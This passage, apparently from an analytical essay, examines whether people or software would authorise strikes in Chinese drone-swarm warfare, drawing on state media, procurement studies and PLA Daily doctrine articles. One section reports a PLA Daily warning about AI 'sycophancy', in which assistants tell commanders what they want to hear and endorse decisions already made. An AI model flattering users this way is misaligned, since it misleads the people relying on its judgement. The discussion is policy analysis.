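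Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post's report, says that researchers monitored the drones' live status on a screen. Each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and strike. The report does not mention anyone approving or cancelling a strike, so although the researchers appear to be on the loop, it does not show that they could veto an attack. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200 Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* repeats the same passage, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

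CCTV added that the drones resist jamming and can continue without contact with the operator. If they can also continue to strike, the operator is on the loop only while the radio works. The university could have programmed them to circle, return home or attack only targets the operator had already approved when the link fails. CCTV did not say which it chose.

### How Atlas found its target

The demonstration of the Atlas system on 25 March 2026 gives some evidence of whether a person or the system chose the target. CETC developed Atlas, which consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV Military (2026) described the test in *首次全流程展示!国产无人机蜂群作战系统震撼亮相*, the text it published with the film. Staff placed three similar-looking targets on a training ground. Atlas scouted the area, "autonomously identified" the one that represented a command vehicle,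 opened a launch hatch and fired a drone, which locked on and hit the target.

According to state television, software picked out the target, but people had already decided where the strike could take place and must have told the system, through an order or its programming, to look for a command vehicle. The account moves straight from identification to launch without mentioning permission. A technician may have pressed a key to approve the launch, and a broadcaster keen to show off the software had little reason to film it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* treats the whole sequence as an allegation.

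CCTV reported that one technician could handle 96 Atlas drones. In a video quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the engineers claimed that the drones could complete a mission with "zero signal" and operate "without human controls". The claims are compatible if the technician normally directs the group and the drones continue alone when the link fails. However, an analyst can cite Atlas as proof of human control or of its absence, depending on which claim they quote.

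According to CCTV, Swarm-2 launches a drone every three seconds so that each has safe airspace. At that rate, one launcher takes 4 minutes and 45 seconds to launch 96 drones, and two launchers working together take 2 minutes and 21 seconds. In the example of two swarms that start 2 km apart and meet after 36 seconds, one launcher could release about a dozen interceptors before the swarms met. An officer approving launches one by one would have three seconds for each, four times as long as for each target in that example.

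Atlas is built for attack, and a defender might use faster launchers or keep interceptors in the air. Still, the calculation suggests that hardware can limit the pace of a swarm fight before the officer does.

### Norinco's command to fire

The arms group Norinco made the most explicit statement about human permission to fire. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* describes the Intelligent Precision Strike System that Norinco presented at the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024. The system sends out drones, builds a model of the battlefield from what they see, tracks targets, plans strikes, distributes firing data and organises follow-up strikes. According to the video at Norinco's stand, it does almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire.

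This puts a person in the loop, since nothing fires without an officer's command. By the time the command is due, software has found the target, classified it and chosen how to hit it. How much judgement the officer exercises may depend on the time available. An officer with a minute to spare can compare the drone's picture with other reports, but may simply approve each plan if many are waiting.

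Judging by its sales video, Norinco thought customers would like a high degree of automation and was content to advertise that people fire the weapons. The customers at an air show include foreign armies, so the video is weak evidence of what the PLA itself demands. Defense One reports that the PLA used the system in an exercise, which makes it more than a mock-up. But its point about commands to fire comes from the video, and the soldiers in the exercise may have used the system differently.

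The system in Norinco's video also strikes targets for which a minute's delay may be tolerable. The video therefore does not show that a Chinese designer would keep requiring a command to fire in a swarm of interceptors, where the pressure to drop that requirement is greatest.

### No public fight between two autonomous swarms

No Chinese exercise described in these broadcasts and reports set one autonomous swarm against another. The October 2026 drill came closest, with a swarm on one side and interceptor drones on the other, but nobody has reported that the interceptors coordinated with one another. In a navy drill that CCTV showed on 4 January 2026, several waves of attack drones flew low toward targets at sea. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that the defenders responded with shipborne missiles and interception systems. The 200-drone test and the Atlas demonstration had no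 opposing swarm. The Beijing Institute of Technology staged the only physical fight between two coordinated groups, using six small laser-armed vehicles in a laboratory.

The PLA may have held such an exercise in secret, but CETC's own assessment of September 2026 suggests a simpler explanation, that the technology was not ready. Liang's summary says Chinese fixed-wing swarms have fully mastered changing formation, planning routes and reallocating tasks. It lists tactical innovation against an opponent as "still being explored", and says swarms must improve at recognising small targets against a cluttered background. Both weaknesses would matter a great deal in swarm-versus-swarm combat, where the opponent reacts and every target is small.

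CETC's admission is more credible than the boasts around it, because a manufacturer has little to gain from understating its own product. CETC does have an interest in making the admission, though, since it also called for more research and more realistic drills, which would bring it work.

Without a swarm-versus-swarm exercise to observe, nobody outside the PLA has seen how its officers use their own judgement when two swarms fight. Claims that they would hand the fight to software, or would refuse to, are based on texts and on demonstrations that did not pit one swarm against another.

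### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Purchasing documents have an advantage over television because the PLA writes them for suppliers and has to say what it wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

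Several requests concern swarms. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to share data among the members of mixed uncrewed swarms, or to combine readings from different sensors to track many moving objects, such as a drone swarm. Another was for a system that would use reinforcement learning, and its wording allowed for scheduling by a "human or agent", which left open whether a person or software would do it.

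The PLA's requests for counter-drone equipment are more modest. It asked for signal jammers to protect its bases and cameras that could spot small drones more than 3 km away. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 3 km in one minute, which gives a guard enough time to raise the alarm and perhaps authorise jamming, but not to consult a headquarters.

Probasco and colleagues also compared the PLA's requests with the US military's six steps of an attack: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, selecting the weapon and the moment, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, which come before the decision to strike, and a few concerned assessing damage.

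The study does not establish that the PLA leaves the decision itself to people, because it largely left out requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which later papers are meant to cover. The collection also contains no secret documents or requests for major weapons. Any of these omissions could easily exclude an order for interceptors that choose and strike their own targets.

In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), the Georgetown researchers write that the PLA is developing swarms of drones that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks on it, though they caution that state media may oversell such systems. They also suggest a motive for automation that has little to do with speed. China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and the PLA may be tempted to use decision software in place of weak and inexperienced officers.

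This temptation would exist even in a slow fight. If the leadership doubts a commander's judgement, giving the commander more time will not restore its confidence. But the software the researchers have in mind mainly advises, and an officer who depends on its advice still holds the authority to act. The article also mentions the danger of drones destroying others from their own side. This would be a constant risk when two swarms fight, and a reason to test the software thoroughly before trusting it with the authority to act.

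A request proves only that some PLA office publicly sought something. Most of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues state that the documents do not show whether a product worked or whether the PLA adopted it, and because the requests are no longer online, other researchers cannot easily check the interpretations. Signed contracts are better evidence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. But an award shows only that the PLA agreed to pay, and a contract for software that picks targets need not specify who will be allowed to activate it.

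## Surveys of what Chinese military texts say about who decides

Drills and purchasing records do not show who authorizes a strike. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 in PLA Daily, China's military newspaper, for statements about artificial intelligence (AI) and command. In 2025, 153 of them, about three a week, asserted in general terms that a human commander has final authority over operations that use AI. Other researchers have read smaller sets of Chinese texts more closely. They mostly find the same insistence on human command, but much less agreement about how far down it extends.

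### Counting articles in PLA Daily

Lim narrowed the collection to about 57,000 articles that deal with AI, command or the Party's control of the army, then searched the full texts for particular themes using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it contained an explicit statement that a person in command, not a machine, makes the final decision or answers for it. Typical wordings were "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop".

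| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Lim concludes from the first two rows that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message that commanders hold authority. If every article asserting that authority is also about AI, as the share in the last row requires, only about one AI article in sixteen makes the point. The others do not necessarily contradict it, because many cover subjects such as training or supplies, where the question rarely comes up.

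This message comes up most naturally in articles that link AI to command, and Lim found that the number of such articles roughly tripled over the same period. Affirmations of the message therefore grew only a little faster than the articles did. PLA Daily has kept repeating the message as coverage of the subject grew, but the figures are weak evidence that it now insists on the message more strongly.

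A keyword search applies the same rule to every article, but it can misclassify them. An article that uses "human-in-the-loop" to describe American policy, or to predict that this stage will soon end, might count as an affirmation. Lim therefore treats the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways, not as a close reading of each article.

For swarm combat, the bigger difficulty is that these phrases do not specify which decision they refer to. For example, the invented sentence "The commander decides when to launch, and the swarm then chooses and strikes its own targets" contains one of the typical wordings, yet it could describe a system with no human in the loop after launch.

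### What the PLA keeps authorizing

Lim argues that nothing appears in PLA Daily without the PLA's permission. The counts therefore show a position that the PLA has repeatedly approved and has not revised, even as its interest in AI grew. Lim calls this evidence of "institutional commitment" rather than sincerity, and does not claim to know what officers privately believe. The counts also don't show what an officer would do with 48 attackers on the screen.

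153 articles in a year are much harder to dismiss as personal opinion than one signed essay. But PLA Daily also printed Li Minghai's 2019 forecast of "neural network decisions" with no human involvement, so the institution authorized the opposite view too. Counting affirmations does not measure how many such forecasts appeared alongside them.

The commitment may have practical effects even if nobody believes in it. An engineer who proposed a swarm that launched itself without a commander's order would have to explain why eight years of official articles did not apply. It would be easier to propose a swarm that picked its own targets, but only after a commander's order.

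### Why only a person can bear responsibility

Lim cites a 2025 PLA Daily article arguing that AI cannot settle who should hold authority and who should answer for its use, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim finds this justification strikingly professional, since it appeals to a commander's duties rather than the Party's need for control.

The argument is that someone must be accountable for the use of force, and software cannot be, because it risks nothing in battle and no court can punish it. The person who will be held accountable should therefore have the authority to decide. Unlike arguments about what machines do badly, this one does not weaken as AI improves, because a more accurate program still could not be tried for its mistakes.

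But a commander can be responsible for an action without having approved it individually. An officer who orders a minefield is responsible for where the mines are laid, although nobody chooses which ship hits one. Likewise, an officer could order the launch of interceptors and be responsible for whatever they ram. The responsibility argument therefore rules out a swarm that no person sent into battle, but is compatible with one that chooses each target itself, which is the weak conclusion drawn from the speed of combat.

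This division of labour is fair only if the officer could have foreseen and prevented the mistake. Otherwise, the officer is punished only because it is convenient. If the interceptors ram a friendly helicopter, for example, anyone who blames the officer has to say what the officer should have done differently, such as checking the flight plans or keeping the interceptors out of that corridor.

Some Chinese writers find responsibility harder to assign than the 2025 article suggests, because many people take part in making and using autonomous weapons and the degree of autonomy varies. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) report this view in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a CNA study of 52 articles from six official outlets, published between October 2017 and December 2020. PLA Daily supplied 69 per cent of the articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found them by searching for "intelligent warfare"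 and "military intelligentization", then coded them by theme.

PLA Daily also defends the human role by calling people the "leading factor" in war, as a 2018 article in Lim's collection does. The idea has Marxist and Maoist roots. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found several arguments for it. Some writers argue that people must still invent, build and manage even the most advanced weapons. A swarm that nobody can stop after launch meets this condition, because people built it. Others say that war remains a conflict between people, and that winning means influencing a human enemy. This is a good reason for people to choose a war's aims, but it has little bearing on interceptors that ram drones over open sea.

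Several writers appeal to human creativity, as Wang Ronghui did. Li Xu made this argument more useful in October 2019, writing that every weapon has an Achilles heel and that people can use their ingenuity to degrade, control and destroy intelligent weapons. An officer who works out how to deceive an enemy swarm may make dozens of interceptions unnecessary. But most of that work happens before the swarm arrives, so it does not require anyone to approve the remaining interceptions.

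### Whether "command" includes a single engagement

Most writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control at the tactical level, where a decision such as which drone to ram would fall.

One article seems to advocate human control of autonomous weapons throughout the OODA loop, which would include each strike. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's footnote for it evidently cites the wrong source, an essay by the historian Wang Gungwu about Chinese emigrants. They may have meant Wang Ronghui, who, according to Iida, placed people at the core of the loop.

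Li Xu also insists that commanders at all levels personally make decisions, determine when operations begin and issue combat orders. Li writes that complete autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race", yet allows that autonomous systems might eventually need no human control, provided that people decide when and how to use them. A commander who orders interceptors to attack an approaching swarm arguably meets all these requirements.

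In an October 2018 PLA Daily article, Lu Zhisheng wrote that automated command systems would support human commanders with information and plans, not replace them. Lu also predicted that uncrewed systems would detect targets automatically and launch operations independently, depending on a target's location, size and state. Lu listed swarm attacks among the forms of combat to expect. The predictions about command systems and uncrewed systems do not necessarily conflict, because the first concerns headquarters and the second concerns weapons. Someone who read only the first could easily think Lu opposed autonomous strikes.

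Researchers have drawn different conclusions from a January 2020 PLA Daily article on what would not change in intelligentized warfare. Iida counts it among the articles that stress the human role. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite it for the prediction that humans will be involved only at the top, supplying the software, data and goals while AI carries out the orders. Both readings can be right, because people who set the goals of a war play a large part in it even if they don't approve any strikes.

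Wei Dong and Kai Gao set the boundary between human and machine decisions at a lower level. In 2019 they proposed that people deploy the forces, choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, after which AI-enabled weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. A person would have to choose all 48 drones if each one counts as a target, but would choose only once if the whole swarm does, leaving the rest to the interceptors.

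According to Lim, PLA Daily's usual position is that commanders should delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene, which puts a human on the loop. An officer has many chances to use this authority in a long campaign, but may have no practical way to use it in a clash that lasts seconds.

Research on swarms themselves does not settle who would decide on strikes. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* links the PLA's interest in swarms to a larger change, from a force of people supported by uncrewed systems to one centred on uncrewed systems. But a force is centred on the part that does most of the fighting, which may not be the part that makes the decisions. A force of one crewed aircraft and 200 drones would be centred on drones even if the pilot approved every strike.

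Ditter lists the advantages that Chinese experts see in uncrewed systems, including swarms: fewer casualties, cheaper drones, easier training for operators and a better chance for weaker armies. The list does not include faster decisions, and easier training is a benefit only if the army still uses human operators. An army could require an officer to approve strikes and still keep all of these benefits, although approval would be harder to organise with very large numbers of cheap drones.

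### Forecasts of machine command

A minority of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample expected machines to eventually replace people completely, because war would become too fast and complex for humans. Some predicted that the present roles would reverse, with people supporting decisions made by machines.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) found the same split in later texts. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 and reported the results in a journal of the US National Defense University. Of those articles, 132 mentioned AI, and 40 discussed its use in military decisions.

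Some of these articles describe three phases:

1. AI helps commanders decide, for example by finding similar battles in military history.
2. AI drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans from a commander's guidance.
3. AI takes part in everything from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

The writers considered the third phase likely, partly because AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and might likewise surpass most commanders. AI has since improved greatly, but an exam is still a poor model of a swarm fight because its questions are clear and the examiners do not try to deceive candidates, as an enemy might by disguising drones as birds.

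Other articles from the same year say that people will remain supreme on the battlefield for the foreseeable future, until a technological singularity arrives. Some argue for keeping a human in the loop because AI has no ethics or empathy and might kill innocent people indiscriminately. If people are in charge because they are more intelligent, they lose that authority once machines overtake them, but the ethical case for human control would remain largely unchanged.

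A few writers doubted that even machines could keep pace with battle. They argued that AI would need the computing power of quantum computers to learn from a battlefield within minutes or seconds. This objection is less serious for swarms, which can do most of their learning in simulations beforehand, but it still matters if the enemy tries something the simulations did not include.

Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers of AI well, including loss of control, biased training data and unintended escalation, but is betting on AI anyway because it believes new forms of war will make many present difficulties irrelevant.

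The surveys agree partly because they draw on the same texts. Iida used articles by Li Minghai, Dong Jianmin and Wang Ronghui, as did Pollpeter and Kerrigan. Lim's collection covers the years of Takagi's articles and most of the years that Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied. When three researchers find human command in PLA Daily, they confirm what the newspaper prints, but their findings are not three independent pieces of evidence about what the PLA plans.

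### Doubts in the technical journals

Specialist journals give more practical reasons for caution. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and analysed 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. The most common affiliation was the National University of Defense Technology, which later ran the test with 200 drones.

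Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. On this reading, a call for better sensors is an indirect way of saying that the present ones are poor. This inference is often sensible, but researchers also call for better sensors when they want a grant to build them. The search terms paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "nuclear weapons", so the collection favours articles about weapons and strategy in general over those about swarms.

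Many authors distrusted the AI of the time because they worried that people could not explain its conclusions, predict its behaviour or be sure of controlling it. They also feared that it could not tell combatants from civilians and might attack its own side. The complaint that AI could not reason has become much less convincing since 2022, but the concern that it could be deceived has held up better, since an enemy will always have reason to design drones that confuse the defender's software.

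Takagi reports that PLA Daily articles from 2023 praise swarms for "emergent" behaviour, meaning that the group does things no single drone could do. Such behaviour may help a swarm win, but it also makes it harder for a commander to foresee what the swarm will do, and so harder to fairly hold the commander responsible for it.

Another worry was the lack of good training data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data of its own to train weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that some military data existed only on paper. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label reliably, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors. Software that recognises hostile drones needs many examples of them, and a new type of enemy drone may not resemble any of them.

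Concern about poor communications can support arguments for either more or less human control. The authors warned that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its ground station, and that a swarm needs a more complex network than a remotely piloted drone because its members must constantly share data. Some recommended better networks, which would help an officer supervise the swarm, while others recommended more autonomy so that the drones would depend less on the link. An author who distrusts AI can therefore still prefer drones that act alone to a swarm that stops working when jammed.

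Testing might show when such autonomy is safe, but the authors doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in every situation. Just twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, jamming or a friendly aircraft nearby, give 1,048,576 combinations. According to Bresnick, the authors also recognised that testing a drone alone is not enough, because it may behave differently in a swarm.

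These are mostly reasons not to rely on AI yet. Only a few rest on the principle that a person must always decide, and the authors generally favoured developing the technology further. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues likewise find that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognise that AI will be difficult to integrate and may create weaknesses an enemy can exploit.

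### Software that flatters its user

Keeping a person in charge helps only if the person exercises independent judgement. On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily warned about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. Liu (2026) summarises the article in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, published in the South China Morning Post. The PLA Daily article attributes the problem to how developers train the models and to user feedback. It warns that in military use such software could reinforce a commander's prejudices, endorse choices already made and leave out the alternatives, leading to tactical and strategic mistakes, losses and collateral damage.

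The warning is about generative AI in command, intelligence assessment and war games. It probably has little direct bearing on the program that steers an interceptor, because that program doesn't converse with officers. Flattery is more likely to do harm earlier, when an officer is deciding whether to attack. For example, an officer who suspects that a distant group of aircraft is hostile might ask an AI assistant to assess it. If the assistant stresses the evidence that fits the suspicion, the officer may order an attack that a more sceptical adviser would have questioned. That attack would still comply with the newspaper's rule about final authority, because the officer made the decision.

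War games could fail in the same way. A staff that tests its interceptor plan against a compliant AI opponent may wrongly conclude that the limits it has set are safe. The mistake would then affect every engagement under that plan, however carefully an officer supervised the fight.

PLA Daily's warning weakens a common assumption behind the human role, that a person and a program check each other's errors, because they can do so only when they can disagree. PLA Daily did not conclude, however, that people should leave the decision to machines.

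### The commanders who would decide

The insistence on experienced commanders comes as China is removing them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022 were now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. In September the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from the Party and the military, and key posts were still vacant, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

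Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust the army's competence, so he removes commanders and hopes that machines will compensate. But the AI may be unreliable too. As Runway, an Australian air force website, summarises the argument, political pressure distorts the data on which the AI depends. For example, a unit afraid to report failure might record a drill as a success even though its interceptors missed half the drones, and engineers might then train software on the false result.

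Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article proposing that AI make up for the failings of PLA officers. This is weak evidence against Lim's view, because the sample ends in 2020 and an official newspaper would be unlikely to publish such a proposal.

Lim's argument is mainly about the high command, which would not approve interceptor launches one by one anyway. The purges could affect a swarm fight through the rules that senior officers set for it and the caution of the officers below them. If only a person can bear responsibility for a strike, that person has a strong motive to avoid the responsibility. A battalion commander who has seen generals purged might ask for orders while the swarm approaches. Another might let the software choose, because a machine's recommendation is easier to defend afterwards than a personal judgement.

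## Proposals to delegate authority before the fight

A battalion commander who asks for orders while a swarm approaches may get them too late. In the second half of 2026, several authors in PLA Daily recommended that superiors decide beforehand what a frontline unit may do, so that it doesn't have to ask during the fight. They were writing about human officers. The same reasoning could apply to a defensive swarm, but then the authority would go to software, and nobody would look at each target before the strike.

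### Mission command in PLA Daily

In mission command, a superior sets the aim and the subordinate chooses the method. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) credits this approach for the rapid decisions of German forces in the Second World War and Israeli forces today. American commanders endorse it in theory, though critics often complain that they micromanage.

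On 30 July 2026, a PLA Daily commentary called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". It argued that dispersed units without real-time orders must decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intent. By late November, the newspaper had published at least three more articles on giving frontline commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL, drawing on a South China Morning Post report.

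Wirth notes that PLA doctrine already prescribes mission command, although Xi's centralisation of power works against it. In February 2025 and June 2026, PLA Daily also published articles on "battlefield execution", the ability of frontline commanders to turn a superior's intent into results. In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, Tang expects the PLA to write regulations that define what these commanders may decide on the spot and how far their units may act. Higher levels would set only general requirements, and each unit would choose its own tactics.

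Later in June, in *辩证看待精确指挥*, a PLA Daily essay on "precise command", Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026) warned that better data tempts commanders to wait for complete information and to interfere in details that subordinates should handle. They wanted commanders to decide how closely to control a unit based on its mission, its ability and the complexity of the battlefield.

### Authority that widens under threat

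The most specific proposal appeared on 18 October in *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力*, an article by Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin (2026) on drawing combat power from "flexible command". They wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. According to DroneXL, they wanted a front-line unit to gain wider authority automatically when a threat appears suddenly, and to lose it when the situation calms down.

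If a hypothetical request passes through three levels of approval and each takes two minutes, the answer arrives after six minutes, in which time drones flying at 180 km/h cover 18 km. In the 2024 scheme of four range bands, that delay would use up 40 per cent of the 15 minutes in which the defender's armed drones could meet the attackers. The PLA could remove most of the delay and still leave every strike to a person, because none of it comes from the slowness of human thought.

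Shi and Zhao also argued that large, fixed command posts are easy to find and to hit with long-range weapons. A unit that already holds authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed. This is a stronger reason than speed for delegating in advance, because a unit that has lost contact with its superiors cannot get their approval even if it has time to ask, and neither can a swarm that has lost its radio link.

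Under the proposal, an officer's authority widens automatically when a sudden threat appears, but someone has to decide that one has appeared. If the same officer decides, they could declare a threat whenever asking permission was inconvenient. A measurable trigger, such as ten or more unidentified drones within 30 km, would prevent this. But an enemy who worked out the trigger could set it off with ten cheap decoys, or avoid it by sending nine real drones at a time.

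Narrowing the unit's authority is no easier. If the wider authority lapsed as soon as fewer than ten drones remained within 30 km, a swarm attacking in waves would switch it on and off, rather like the laboratory vehicle that lost its fight while switching between two rules. A delay before the authority lapsed would help, but the unit would then keep its wider powers for some time after the danger had passed.

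Shi and Zhao limit how far authority can be delegated. They write that campaign and strategic operations stay under centralised command and that flexibility has "boundaries". Ramming enemy drones over a defended base would normally fall within those limits, but shelling their launch site might not, especially if it lay on another country's territory.

### Delta as Chinese authors read it

On 2 November Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, of the Air Force Research Institute, described how Ukraine's army already delegates authority before the fight. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote. Ukraine's Delta system gives frontline units shared data on targets. As DroneXL reports their account, troops can hit a target inside their assigned area without asking again if they received the authority beforehand.

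Each unit has an assigned area where it may strike without asking permission. This works well for a fixed gun position. But a drone flying at 50 metres per second crosses an area 10 km wide in 200 seconds, and an interceptor chasing it may reach the boundary before catching it. The interceptor must then break off unless the neighbouring unit has already agreed to let it through. An area meant for artillery would therefore need extra rules to suit a fight between swarms.

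A Ukrainian soldier with permission to fire "without asking again" still looks at the target and decides whether to fire. The soldier can hold back on seeing that the supposed command post is an ambulance. If an army gives the same permission to interceptor software, it removes both the request to headquarters and the soldier's fresh look at the target. The only human judgement left is that of whoever set the limits, along with any power to stop the swarm later.

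PLA Daily printed the article on its page about foreign militaries, so it describes how Ukraine fights and is at most an indirect recommendation. Any effect may be slow, since the PLA has generally needed a year or more to adopt Ukrainian methods. ISW attributes this delay partly to an institutional culture that discourages departures from high-level directives.

### Sergeants in an air-defence regiment

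One unit had started delegating before the series began. *作战指挥席迎来“军士模块长”* (Li Feng, 2026), a PLA Daily report of 28 June, describes an air-defence regiment of the Central Theatre Command's air force. Battalion and company officers used to control all the equipment and crews, which made the chain of command long and the response slow. The regiment divided its troops into modules, such as one for low-altitude interception and one for ammunition supply, and put sergeants in charge of them.

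Officers now issue only the core task. Sergeants can decide how to mobilise their module, move in column, camouflage a position and pack up the equipment. The examples do not include opening fire. In the exercise Li describes, Sergeant Qin Jinchuan, who leads a missile-launch module, orders the crew to move under "plan no. 2", so even when sergeants make these decisions, they rely on plans prepared in advance.

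Superiors immediately rejected Qin's first plan for a move because it covered equipment handling but neglected concealment, emergencies and ammunition. Qin then studied with the battalion and company officers and drilled the module in unexpected situations. The regiment trained the sergeants as well as giving them authority, and it could see from a bad plan what a particular sergeant still had to learn. Engineers can also test interceptor software, but a good result against a scripted opponent is a poor guide to how the software will respond to something new.

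A comment printed with the report says that the old system no longer suits an age when seconds matter. The regiment responded by shortening the path between people. On 6 September, PLA Daily made a similar case in *激发小型作战单元动力活力*, an article on small combat units that can scout, raid and direct fire independently. Both articles accept that central control is too slow for modern combat, but neither concludes that people should be taken out of the decision.

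### From officers to swarms

To extend this reasoning to a swarm, a commander would have to write down which targets it may strike, where, for how long and who can call it off. None of the Chinese texts described so far combines all of these limits in a proposal for a defensive swarm. Several contain one or two of them, but none sets a time limit. Wei Dong and Kai Gao have people choose the targets, Lu Zhisheng's conditions for an autonomous launch include the target's location, and PLA Daily usually keeps the commander's authority to intervene.

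A PLA Daily article reported by The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) favours something close to advance delegation, in which humans plan and AI executes with some human oversight. It also criticises AI for working within predefined boundaries, whereas commanders can respond to events as they unfold. That limit makes AI a poor commander, but delegation in advance relies on it as a safeguard, because it would make AI more predictable in carrying out a plan, provided the boundaries are the right ones.

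Zhu and Cai's criteria are hard to apply to a swarm. Its mission is simple, which favours loose control, but the airspace around it may be crowded, which favours tight control. Its ability is also hard to judge until a real enemy has tried to deceive it.

### What a commander could settle before launch

Suppose a company guards a fuel depot on the coast with 60 interceptor drones. Its radar detects 48 drones approaching over the sea, 40 km away, at 180 km/h. The interceptors fly at the same speed, and the commander wants them to meet the attackers 15 km out. They have to take off when the attackers are 30 km away, which leaves the commander 3 minutes and 20 seconds to decide. The swarms meet five minutes after launch. The attackers then need another 3 minutes and 20 seconds to get within 5 km of the depot, where guns take over the defense.

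These figures do not include the time it takes to launch all 60 drones. The figures and the limits in the table are invented, except for the description of a target, which is based on the height, speed and radar size in the draft Chinese standard for "low, slow and small" aircraft.

| Judgement | Limit set before launch | What may come up in the fight |
|---|---|---|
| What the swarm may hit | Aircraft below 1,000 metres, slower than 200 km/h, with a radar cross-section under 2 square metres | A friendly drone returning late fits the description |
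| Where it may fight | Over the sea, 5 to 15 km from the depot | Some attackers turn toward a fishing harbour just outside the area |
| How long it may fight | Ten minutes from launch | A second wave arrives in the ninth minute |
| How many interceptors it may use | 48, with 12 held back | Half of the attackers turn out to be decoys |
| Who may stop it | The commander can recall the whole swarm | A rescue helicopter appears while the enemy is jamming the link |

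The commander can settle much of the middle column without hurry, in some cases weeks before the fight. That includes the gravest moral judgement, how much risk to friendly and civilian aircraft is acceptable for the sake of the fuel. An officer with three-quarters of a second per target could not weigh that properly.

The events in the right-hand column are harder to plan for. A careful commander would foresee some of them and add rules, such as giving friendly drones an identification signal. But any rule can end up applying to a case that its author did not imagine. For example, the area limit clearly requires letting attackers go if they turn toward the harbour, which may be terrible if there are people there. Someone has to notice when the situation is no longer the one the commander wrote the rules for.

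Better sensors do not remove this problem. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (5 November 2026) argues that intelligent technology has made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty remains in every link of the command chain and is now harder to see. In the example, the screen might show 48 neat red marks, although the software had assigned only 60 per cent confidence to nine of them.

The fight lasts 200 seconds, which is far too short for 48 separate approvals but long enough for a commander to make one decision about the whole swarm. If the helicopter appears and the commander holds the interceptors back for a minute, the attackers gain 3 km of the 10 km in which the swarm may fight. The commander can decide beforehand that sparing a crewed aircraft is worth giving up that distance, but has to judge during the fight whether this particular helicopter is on a rescue flight or is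 part of the attack.

If the enemy jams the link, the commander can no longer recall the drones, and only the limits set before launch still constrain them. The area limit may fail, because false navigation signals can mislead a drone about where it is. A time limit is a simple and more robust precaution, because it relies on an onboard clock that needs no outside signal. With a ten-minute limit, an interceptor flying at 50 metres per second could travel at most 30 km, even if it had lost both its link and its bearings.

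Conditions in this example favor the commander because the radar detects the swarm early, the fight takes place over water, and the attackers come in one group. If a mother ship released the drones 10 km from the depot, the commander would have no time to choose limits for that attack and would have to rely on a standing permission written before anyone had seen the situation.

### The objection from Party control

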